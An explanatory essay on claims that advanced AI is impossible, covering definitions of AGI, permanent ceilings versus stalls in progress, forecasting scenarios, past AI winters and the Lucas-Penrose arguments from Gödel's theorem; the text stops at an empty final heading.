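# The claim that advanced AI is impossible, and what it means for forecasts of AI's impact

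## What is denied when advanced AI is called impossible

People who call advanced AI impossible claim that some fundamental limit, rather than a temporary shortage of money, data or ideas, will always keep machines from matching human intelligence. The strongest current form of the claim comes from Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an essay defending their 2022 book on the subject. They write that "no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence", and call this claim "modal and universal", meaning that it concerns what could ever happen and covers every machine anyone might build. A single machine that achieved general intelligence would refute the claim, but it cannot be proved by listing the failures of existing machines. Landgrebe and Smith accept this. They think many tests of AI are badly flawed, but say that these flaws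 do not vindicate their thesis.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive task at least as well as a capable human. Superintelligence is an AI system that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people define these terms differently, and much of the disagreement over whether advanced AI is "impossible" arises because people are denying different things, or denying the same thing more or less strongly.

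### What the sceptics deny

Superintelligence could be impossible even if AGI is possible. Machines might reach the level of a good engineer, doctor or teacher, and so on through every field, and then never improve. But a limit that kept machines below the level of a capable human would rule out both. Few people expect progress to stop exactly at our level. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI in the 1990s, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point" (*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, 2026). Musser also distinguishes how good a system is from how general it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

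Human-like cognition is another distinct target. According to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever. Writing such a program did not require copying Carlsen's mind. If engineers managed the same across law, medicine and research, the result would be AGI that bore little resemblance to human thought. So a proof that machines cannot think as humans do would not show that they cannot perform the same tasks.

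Calling advanced AI impossible can also mean denying that a machine could have understanding, or consciousness. Goldfeder and colleagues describe a view, which they trace to the philosopher John Searle, that a system could pass every performance test for AGI and still only simulate intelligence because it has no subjective experience. They set this view aside as untestable. Even if it is correct, it has little bearing on whether people or machines do a given job. Axios (2026) reported, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, that a demonstration video for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed the model formatting a legal contract while it handled other jobs. Formatting is clerical work, but if a later system also drafts the contract, and the contract holds up in court, the client has what a lawyer would have supplied, whether or not the system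 understood it.

AI could have large effects on society without being AGI. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales who doubts that Astra is AGI, told Information Age in September 2026 that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, but that would not reduce the harm to a hospital that lost its records to an attack by such a system. Conversely, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Definition of AGI* that their measure of progress towards AGI does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy.

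### How strongly they deny it

The boldest sceptics hold that AGI is *impossible in principle* because logic, mathematics or the laws of nature rule it out, whatever resources are available. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued against machine minds using Gödel's theorem, a result about statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove. The physicist Roger Penrose later extended the argument. If such an argument works, it applies to computers of any size. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) describes both versions and rejects them.

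Something can also be *impossible in practice*, meaning that no law forbids it but it needs knowledge, time or resources that nobody could ever obtain. The clearest case is the argument that van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, make in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, and hence that some program could reproduce it. But they deny that anyone can find such a program by machine learning, a task they call "possible in principle but provably infeasible". Their claim is about "human(-like or -level)" cognition, which treats human-like and human-level as one target, although the chess example shows that they are different. They aim their theorem at every learning method, present or future, but their conclusion about actual systems covers only a limited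 period. They call it astronomically unlikely that anything built in "the next few decades or so" will be like a human mind, which is a much weaker claim than that nothing ever will be.

Landgrebe and Smith are harder to place. Their abstract describes AGI as "mathematically impossible", which sounds like Lucas. Later in the essay, though, they allow that a computer might in principle simulate a brain, and say this is compatible with their claim that the models such a simulation needs are unobtainable in practice. On that reading they are close to van Rooij and colleagues, but they also write that the behaviour of complex systems lies outside the scope of mathematics, which reads like a claim of principle again. The difference affects how far to trust the conclusion, because rejecting an argument from principle requires finding a mistake in it, while an argument from practice can also fail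 if somebody finds a route to AGI that its authors did not consider.

The mildest form of the claim is that advanced AI is *out of reach of current methods*. On this view, scaling up today's techniques will not get there, though other techniques perhaps will. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of large language models, has long held this view. In an interview with the World Science Festival, he said it was always obvious that more data would improve the models, and equally obvious that this was "not enough to get to artificial general intelligence". Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do from far less reading, whereas today's models are trained on the entire internet. Neither says that AGI can never be built, and Marcus even co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which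 sets out in detail what reaching the goal would involve. A forecaster who cites such critics as evidence that advanced AI is impossible has misread their position.

A person can make stronger claims of impossibility about some things than about others. They can consistently think that machine consciousness is impossible in principle, that AGI is out of reach of current methods, and that large economic effects from AI are already on their way.

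### The view that "AGI" names nothing definite

Some critics reject the question of whether AGI is possible. Hanna and Bender (2025) write in *The Myth of AGI* that the term "famously lacks a precise meaning" and that its definitions mostly suit whoever is trying to build or sell AGI. They cite OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which set the bar at a system able to generate $100 billion in profit.

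The definition of AGI can determine whether the claim that it is impossible is true. On the profit test, the claim is a prediction about a company's profits. The researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they included all computable environments in that range. Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could perform strongly across all of them, so if AGI means such a system, it is impossible. At the other extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI. If so, the claim was already false when Landgrebe and Smith wrote their latest essay.

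A formal version of the complaint comes from Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*. For Majumdar, "this system is AGI" has no truth value until the speaker supplies four things:

- a family of tasks
- a probability distribution over those tasks, which fixes how often each one comes up
- a measure of performance
- a budget of computing power, memory, data and time

Without them, strong claims about AGI are "not false but undefined", and forecasts of its arrival date are category errors. This doesn't support the claim that AGI is impossible, because if "AGI by 2040" is undefined, so is "AGI never". Majumdar says that the framework is not an argument against progress in AI. The paper does contain impossibility theorems, one of which is that no computable procedure can certify in every case whether a system is AGI. This limits what anyone can verify, but a system might still be AGI even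 if nobody can certify it. The dozens of theorems collected in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) shouldn't be read as ruling out advanced AI either. The survey assumes from the outset that intelligent behaviour is computable, and its main lesson is about guarantees of safety and security.

People who dislike the term "AGI" disagree about the technology. Hanna and Bender regard chatbots as programs that are good at predicting words from other words. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think AGI is a flawed concept because human intelligence was never general, but they want the field to aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and suggested in the same interview that it is "sort of" here.

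Claims that AGI is possible or impossible can't be assessed unless they define AGI, but this problem seems solvable for anyone willing to commit to a definition. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split that into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates this approach highly for specifying exactly whom the machine has to match, but finds that it leaves unclear whether a system may wait for a human to prompt it. The choice of abilities and their equal weights are debatable, but under this definition "no machine will ever score 100%" is a claim that could be true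 or false.

### From Turing's list to 2026

Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden human and tries to tell which is which. He then discussed nine objections to the idea that a machine could do well at this game.

| Objection | What it holds | Turing's reply |
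|---|---|---|
| Theological | Thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave to humans alone | This restricts God's power to give a soul to anything else |
| "Heads in the sand" | Thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope they cannot exist | Those who feel this need consolation more than refutation |
| Mathematical | Gödel's theorem and similar results limit what any machine can do | Nobody has proved that the human intellect escapes such limits |
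| Consciousness | A machine would have to feel, and to know what it had written | By that standard nobody can be sure that other people think |
| Various disabilities | A machine will never be kind, fall in love, learn from experience or do something really new | People generalise from the machines they have seen, all of them very limited |
| Lady Lovelace's | A machine originates nothing and does only what we order | Machines surprised Turing "with great frequency" |
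| Continuity in the nervous system | Nerves vary smoothly, while digital machines jump between separate states | An interrogator could not exploit the difference |
| Informality of behaviour | No set of rules covers what a person should do in every situation | People may lack rules of conduct and still obey laws of nature |
| Extrasensory perception | A telepathic human could outguess the machine | A strong argument, which calls for a "telepathy-proof room" |

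The objection from telepathy has dropped out of the debate, but several of the other objections Turing considered remain under new names. Lucas built on the mathematical objection eleven years later, and Searle's position is closely related to the objection from consciousness. The objection from informality is a recognisable precursor of Landgrebe and Smith's case, which rests on the difficulty of modelling complex systems. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own side. He predicted instead that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

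For decades sceptics hardly needed to argue their case. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s, when AI research was in a lean period, people took anyone who talked of building thinking machines for "a nutcase". By 2026 sceptics did have to argue. In February four academics declared in *Nature* that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", and Daily Nous quoted the passage to its readership of philosophers in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the four had mistaken high test scores for the flexible competence that the term originally meant. In September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed that his company had reached AGI. Five weeks later Landgrebe and Smith published their "no machine will ever" claim.

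It is easier to say what AI systems can do in December 2026 than what to call them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had helped to solve long-open mathematical problems before it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. Astra also works directly inside ordinary software, where it can lay out a circuit board or draft a tax return. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, described the model as "meaningful progress towards generalisation" but declined to call it AGI.

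## A permanent ceiling compared with slow, stalled and fast progress

Most arguments about the future of AI concern how quickly it will improve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, cite two pieces from 2025 that give starkly different answers. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and leave humans far behind within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. People who say that AGI is impossible claim instead that machines will never exceed some level of capability, short of a capable human's, however fast or slowly they approach it.

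Slow progress therefore leads to a different outcome from a permanent ceiling. If capability doubles every ten years instead of every year, machines take ten times as long to reach the human level, but they still reach it and then pass it. Under a ceiling below the human level, they never reach it. Someone who expects AGI in 2150 may sound like a sceptic in 2026, but they contradict Landgrebe and Smith as directly as Kokotajlo does.

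### Two paths that start alike

Suppose that one measure of capability starts at 1 and doubles without limit. A second also starts at 1 and grows at almost the same rate, but under a ceiling of 100. The usual way to describe the second path is a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S: it rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Its formula here is

y = 100 / (1 + 99/g)

where g is the growth factor of the unlimited path, so that g is 8 after three doublings. While g is small, y is nearly equal to it. As g grows, 99/g shrinks towards zero and y creeps up on 100 without ever getting there. The table adds a third path with a ceiling of 1,000, which has the same formula with 1,000 in place of 100 and 999 in place of 99.

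| Doublings of the unlimited path | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three doublings, someone whose measurements were off by 10% could not tell which path they were on, or tell a ceiling of 100 from one of 1,000. After ten doublings the difference is obvious, but by then the lower path has almost finished rising.

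Fast progress doesn't rule out a ceiling. The path with a ceiling of 100 makes its largest gain between the sixth and seventh doublings, when capability climbs from 39 to 56. People at that point would see capability improving by more than ever before, even though it was already about halfway to the ceiling.

The effect of a ceiling also depends on where humans are on the scale. If a capable human scores 50, the path with a ceiling of 100 reaches that level only one doubling later than the unlimited path, so the ceiling doesn't prevent AGI. If a capable human scores 150, that path never reaches human level. To rule out AGI, a sceptic therefore has to show that progress will stop below human level, not just that it must stop somewhere, which almost everyone accepts.

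### What people have read into the curves

Real measurements of AI have the same problem. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the software tasks that a system completes half the time. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes. Horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve to them because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings, when only the left side of the curve is available.

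Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve. Their curve, from February 2026, had growth starting to slow on 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. They also built a more elaborate model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for training in step-by-step reasoning, which took off in late 2024. In this model, the data look exponential because reasoning picked up just as the basic models were levelling off. The reasoning curve was projected to start slowing in June 2026 and then plateau.

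Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026, showed that the next model released did not follow the forecast. The miss counts against the curve, but Ge and colleagues had written that data alone could not rule out either kind of growth, and that they found continued exponential improvement plausible. They also argued that the trend may depend on a new breakthrough, as large as reasoning, arriving each time the last one runs out. One missed forecast does not refute that. Even a correct forecast would have described a stall rather than a permanent ceiling, because in their model another breakthrough would set capability rising again.

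The blog post gives an example of this from aviation. Airspeed records came from three or four generations of engine, each of which improved, reached its limit and gave way to a better one. The last reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody has had enough reason to pay for anything faster. An engineer who had plotted only the speeds of propeller planes might have found a real limit for them and been wrong to apply it to all aircraft. In November, *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Stanford study that finds that scaling is hitting limits. Similarly, if the study is right, AGI may be out of reach of current methods, but showing that it is out of reach of all methods would take a further argument.

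Progress can also look flat because of the measure chosen. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same loss, so by that measure OpenAI made no progress between them. But o3 scored 149 for capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

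Even METR's time horizon isn't a uniform scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a human anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR has also warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the chart went flat beyond that point, the first explanation to consider would be the limits of the tasks.

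### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, has published the clearest comparison of different speeds of progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios, without giving probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and used standard foresight methods such as looking for early signs of change and mapping what drives it. They extended past trends to make each scenario concrete. Their evidence runs to October 2025.

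| Scenario | The best AI systems in 2030 | Software task completed half the time | Assumption behind that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much as in 2025: short, clearly defined tasks, with a lot of prompting and checking by humans | 4 hours | The horizon doubles once more, then stops |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined work of hours or days; humans review important decisions | 2 days | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last |
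| Progress continues | Professional digital projects of about a month, under broad human direction; still weak at learning on the job | 24 days | The horizon keeps doubling every seven months |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks and can revise their own strategies; robots still mostly lag | More than a month | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |

The days in the table are 24 hours long, so "24 days" is 576 hours of human work, or more than 14 ordinary working weeks. The scenarios also include scores for AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on everything. If progress accelerates, those scores rise to 5 on seven abilities but only 4 on physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. Hobbs and colleagues reserve "AGI" for a variant with a 5 on all nine, a stricter standard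 than one covering only cognitive tasks.

The "progress slows" assumption describes a slowdown without a ceiling. If the horizon's first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 30% longer than the one before, the tenth takes about six years and the twentieth about 85. To people living through the twentieth, AI would seem to have stopped improving for good. But the doublings never end, so the horizon eventually exceeds any given length.

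Forecast dates depend heavily on how quickly progress accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues calculate that if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the capabilities of their fastest scenario would arrive in 2027. If each came only 3% faster, they would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration, by 2037. These figures are illustrative, as Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge, and energy shortages could slow progress after 2030. People who dispute the figures disagree about when these capabilities will arrive, whereas Landgrebe and Smith would say they never will.

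Several things could cause the stall. Larger models and more training in reasoning might stop bringing improvements, or developers might run short of computing power or data. Investors might lose interest, the public might turn against the technology, or governments might stop it, on purpose or by accident. The scenario also assumes that progress isn't restarted by a new invention like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, although Hobbs and colleagues think some useful inventions are likely by 2030.

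Most of these causes are reversible. Investors can come back, and governments can repeal laws. The cause that sounds most like impossibility, that progress would "hit fundamental limits", refers to the limits of existing approaches. The scenario also covers only the period to 2030. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then level off. Some of the experts they consulted expected slow progress to 2030 but human-level systems in later decades. Others doubted that AI would reach human level even over decades. This is the closest anyone in the paper comes to Landgrebe and Smith's position, but it is still a claim about a limited period.

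The paper compares a stall to the history of passenger aircraft. Their speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots (roughly 930 km/h) because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. It has stayed there for more than sixty years, although other aircraft have flown almost four times as fast. Airliners stopped getting faster because higher speeds were impractical, and a plateau of this kind can last longer than a person's career even though no law of nature requires it.

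AI has not stalled at its 2025 level. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported that progress on three of four measures had sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress was steady on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, so other skills may not have improved as quickly. In November, METR's researchers were still finding rapid gains in skills relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

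The strongest argument for slower progress is based on how AI performs in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those that AI could handle inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs should account for this large gap. OpenAI's internal figure still rose between June and October 2026, though much more slowly than the forecasts implied, so Naam's evidence counts against fast progress but does not support a ceiling.

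### Stalls that end

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, includes a scenario called "Plateau" in *The future of AI*. It assumes that developers use up the good data on the internet, AI agents remain bad at long tasks, businesses adopt AI gradually, and funding runs out. In the scenario, progress has flattened by late 2026. In early 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI gambles on one last training run, using five times as much computing power as any public model has used.

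CFG wrote two endings to "Plateau". In "A bright winter", the training run disappoints, AI stocks crash and many start-ups fold, but people keep finding uses for the systems they already have. Investors cautiously return during 2028. In "Decentralised mayhem", the training run succeeds and the new system works reliably for much longer. A rival publishes a comparable model within months, somebody removes its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The plateau is therefore temporary in this second ending. The two stories are identical until the training run finishes, so nobody in them could tell from the flat years which ending was coming.

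Late 2026 looks little like CFG's version of it, but AI has stalled before. Historians usually count two main "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 2000. One earlier setback came in 1966, when a committee of scientists told the US government that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The National Research Council, which had spent some $20 million on the work, ended its support.

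Some of these setbacks came with an argument about limits. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued that many of AI's best methods worked only on toy problems, because the number of possibilities to search explodes as a problem grows. The government then ended support for AI research at most British universities. Lighthill was right about the explosion, which AI researchers already knew about, but if he thought nobody would find a way around it, he was wrong. Large-scale British funding returned in 1983, with a programme worth £350 million.

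In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which emphasised the limits of neural networks with a single layer. Researchers already knew that networks with several layers did not have these limits, but nobody knew how to train one. Funding for neural networks was hard to find until the mid-1980s, when John Hopfield, David Rumelhart and others revived the subject and backpropagation, a practical training method, came into wide use. Today's language models are neural networks with many layers, trained with backpropagation.

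The second winter began when the market for computers specialised for AI collapsed in 1987. Companies also found that their expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, were expensive to maintain, could not learn and made absurd mistakes when given unusual inputs. The method itself had reached its limits, and the recovery came mostly from a different approach, learning from data.

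The historian Thomas Haigh argues that there was no real AI winter in the 1970s. Between 1973 and mid-1978, supposedly the darkest years, membership of the main American group for AI researchers grew from 1,241 to 3,500. A few large laboratories lost much of their funding, but the field kept growing, so a fall in funding is poor evidence even of a stall, let alone of a permanent ceiling.

The two AI winters are good evidence against inferring a permanent ceiling from a stall in progress, since people have made that inference before and been wrong. They are much weaker evidence that no ceiling exists. Both happened when machines were far below human level at most things, and progress toward a ceiling could stall and recover several times before reaching it.

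### Telling them apart

A permanent ceiling is about where progress ends, while a stall, slow progress and fast progress describe its pace at a given time. A forecaster can combine them, and might expect fast progress until 2030 and then a permanent ceiling, or a twenty-year stall followed by AGI. No number of years without progress could establish that AGI is impossible, because a long enough stall would look the same. The sceptic needs an argument for why the limit exists, and cannot get one from the trend in capabilities.

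| | Level | Duration | Cause | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Capability never passes a certain level; if AGI is impossible, that level is below a capable human | Permanent | A limit set by logic or nature, or by what anyone could ever know or afford | A machine that passes the level |
| Stall | Capability stays about where it is for now; the final level is left open | Years or decades, after which progress may resume | A method runs out, or money, data, energy or permission does | New systems succeed where older ones failed, on tests that are still hard enough to show it |
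| Slow progress | Capability passes any given level eventually | Decades or centuries to AGI | Discoveries get harder and inputs get more expensive | Doublings speed up, in real work as well as on tests; or progress stops altogether |
| Fast progress | Capability passes the human level soon, unless a ceiling gets in the way | Years to AGI | More computing power, new methods, and AI that helps to build better AI | Doublings take longer and longer, or test scores rise while real work hardly changes |

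## Arguments that human thought is not computation

The oldest arguments for a permanent limit on AI start from the human mind. If human thinking is not computation, perhaps no computer will ever think. Computation here means following a finite set of exact rules, one step at a time. A Turing machine is the standard idealised device that does this. With enough time and memory, it could do anything an ordinary computer does, including running a neural network.

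But machines can match people at a task without thinking the way people do, as chess programs show. A forecaster therefore needs to know which tasks, if any, machines could not do if such an argument were correct.

### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

In his first incompleteness theorem of 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer could check any proof in it, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

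Gödel showed how to build such a statement. He coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a claim about what a system can prove becomes a claim about arithmetic. This let him write, for a system S, a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in S". If S proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, because S is strong enough to check proofs. But that contradicts G, and a consistent system cannot prove both. So if S is consistent, G has no proof in S, which is what G states, and G is therefore true.

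Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system. Its built-in assumptions are the axioms, its operations are the rules, and the statements it produces as true are the theorems.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
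4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do, and the mind is not a machine.

An obvious remedy is to give the machine the sentence it can't prove as an extra axiom. Lucas replies that this makes a different machine, which has its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that kept adding such sentences forever would have one, because it would have to add them by some rule, and that rule would be part of the system. Lucas is right about the mathematics here. Turing had objected that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas answers that he is asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are better, and that one difference is enough to show they are not the same.

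The weak point is the claim that we can see that the sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that too, as Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that S is consistent, because G and the statement "S is consistent" are equivalent. Basic arithmetic is enough to prove this equivalence, as Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency, so we have an advantage over a machine only if we know that the machine is consistent.

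We have good reasons to think that small, familiar formal systems are consistent. But a system that captures everything a human mind can do might be as complicated as a brain. Putnam (1995), in a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, imagines the program for such a system printed as a volume the size of the New York telephone book. Nobody who read it could be sure that the program would never produce a falsehood. Putnam thinks Lucas confused the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent with a vastly complicated mathematical claim about that program. A mathematician could be confident of the first claim without knowing whether the second is true.

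The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made a related objection in 1967, that we might never understand our own program well enough to write down its Gödel sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might well help write the sentence down, but that would not show anyone that it was true.

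People may also have blind spots of the same kind. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can assert it consistently.

### Minds and machines that make mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. Lucas calls these contradictions "mistakes rather than set policies". In standard logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, but people who notice a contradiction withdraw one half of it. He concludes that people are fallible but not inconsistent in the relevant sense, and that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to the theorem.

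Putnam disagrees that Gödel's theorem applies to a machine that simulates mathematicians who change their minds about what they have proved. Such a machine must also be able to retract its assertions, and the theorem concerns statements that a system proves once and for all, which a computer can always list one by one. If a program can retract statements, there may be no way to list the ones it will never retract, because nobody can tell at any given moment which ones will last.

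This also undermines Lucas's step from machines to formal systems when the machine is a modern AI system. A language model follows exact rules for predicting words, but those rules don't guarantee that its sentences are true. It sometimes produces a faulty proof or contradicts itself, so it is not a consistent theorem prover, and Gödel's theorem does not limit what it can assert. It can follow Gödel's reasoning about ordinary arithmetic and conclude that the Gödel sentence is true, on the same informal grounds a mathematician would give. Making mistakes is not an advantage, but both the model and the mathematician can check their work.

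### Penrose's versions

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He asks whether mathematicians could be using an algorithm, meaning an exact procedure that a computer could run, that is *sound*, in the sense that everything it proves is true. His argument is roughly this:

1. If our mathematical reasoning were a sound algorithm, we could not know that the algorithm was sound.
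2. But we could know it, because we would see that each of its axioms was true and each of its rules valid.
3. Our mathematical reasoning, with its errors corrected, is sound.
4. So it is not an algorithm.

Chalmers accepts the first of these claims and is willing to grant that our underlying reasoning is sound despite our errors. He rejects the idea that we could inspect the algorithm rule by rule. A neural network, or a program that imitated a brain, would not be made up of axioms and rules of inference. Logicians can construct an equivalent system that has them, but its rules might be as complicated as the original network, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they were valid.

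In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) grants that a sound algorithm whose soundness we could never recognise is logically possible, but calls it a "very far-fetched possibility". Such an algorithm would have to settle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and settling those questions did not help our ancestors survive. He thinks it more likely that natural selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But selection could equally have favoured a general-purpose, computational way of learning that people only later applied to set theory. In any case, an argument about which explanation is more plausible can't show that machine intelligence is impossible in principle.

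Penrose's 1994 book also contains a newer argument, which does not require us to inspect the algorithm at all:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. Call this assumption "I am F".
2. My reasoning is sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the statement "I am F" added.
3. It follows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true and that F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out, by assuming that I am F, that this sentence is true, and reasoning from that assumption is exactly what F′ is supposed to capture.
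5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F may be.

Chalmers finds this argument much more challenging than anything in Lucas. He traces the mistake to the assumption that I know for certain that my own reasoning is sound. To show that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, he constructs a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". If I believed it, my beliefs would be inconsistent. I am certain that they are consistent, so I conclude that I do not believe it. But that is what the sentence states, so now I do believe it, and I have contradicted myself. Any reasoner that is certain of its own consistency, and can do basic arithmetic and reflect on its own beliefs, runs into the same contradiction, whether or not it is a computer. So the contradiction in Penrose's argument is no reason to reject the assumption that we are computers.

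Penrose answers that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it asserts only that particular computations will never finish. He describes an imaginary reasoner that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. Chalmers's troublesome sentence is not a statement of this kind, so the reasoner never has to assert it. This shows that some self-trust is coherent. But Penrose defines this reasoner as infallible and acknowledges that it is not a computer, and the dispute is about whether human mathematicians resemble it.

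His claim is also about ideal mathematical understanding, which real mathematicians only approximate. He allows that it may "perhaps seem not unreasonable" that real mathematicians are entirely computational even though their ideal is not, but he then wonders how they can strive for it. Forecasters don't need to solve that puzzle, because they only have to compare machines with real mathematicians.

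Logicians have mostly criticized the argument from Gödel. Putnam called the appearance of Penrose's book "a sad episode in our current intellectual life". Feferman's criticism is more telling because he shares Penrose's conclusion. He is convinced of the "extreme implausibility" of a computational model of the mind, partly because mathematicians find proofs through insight and inspiration rather than by searching mechanically through every possible proof, but he writes that the argument from Gödel does nothing to strengthen his conviction. He also reports Gödel's more cautious view, from a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Someone who believes that human minds have limits too can accept the second option.

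### What Gödel's theorem would stop a machine from doing

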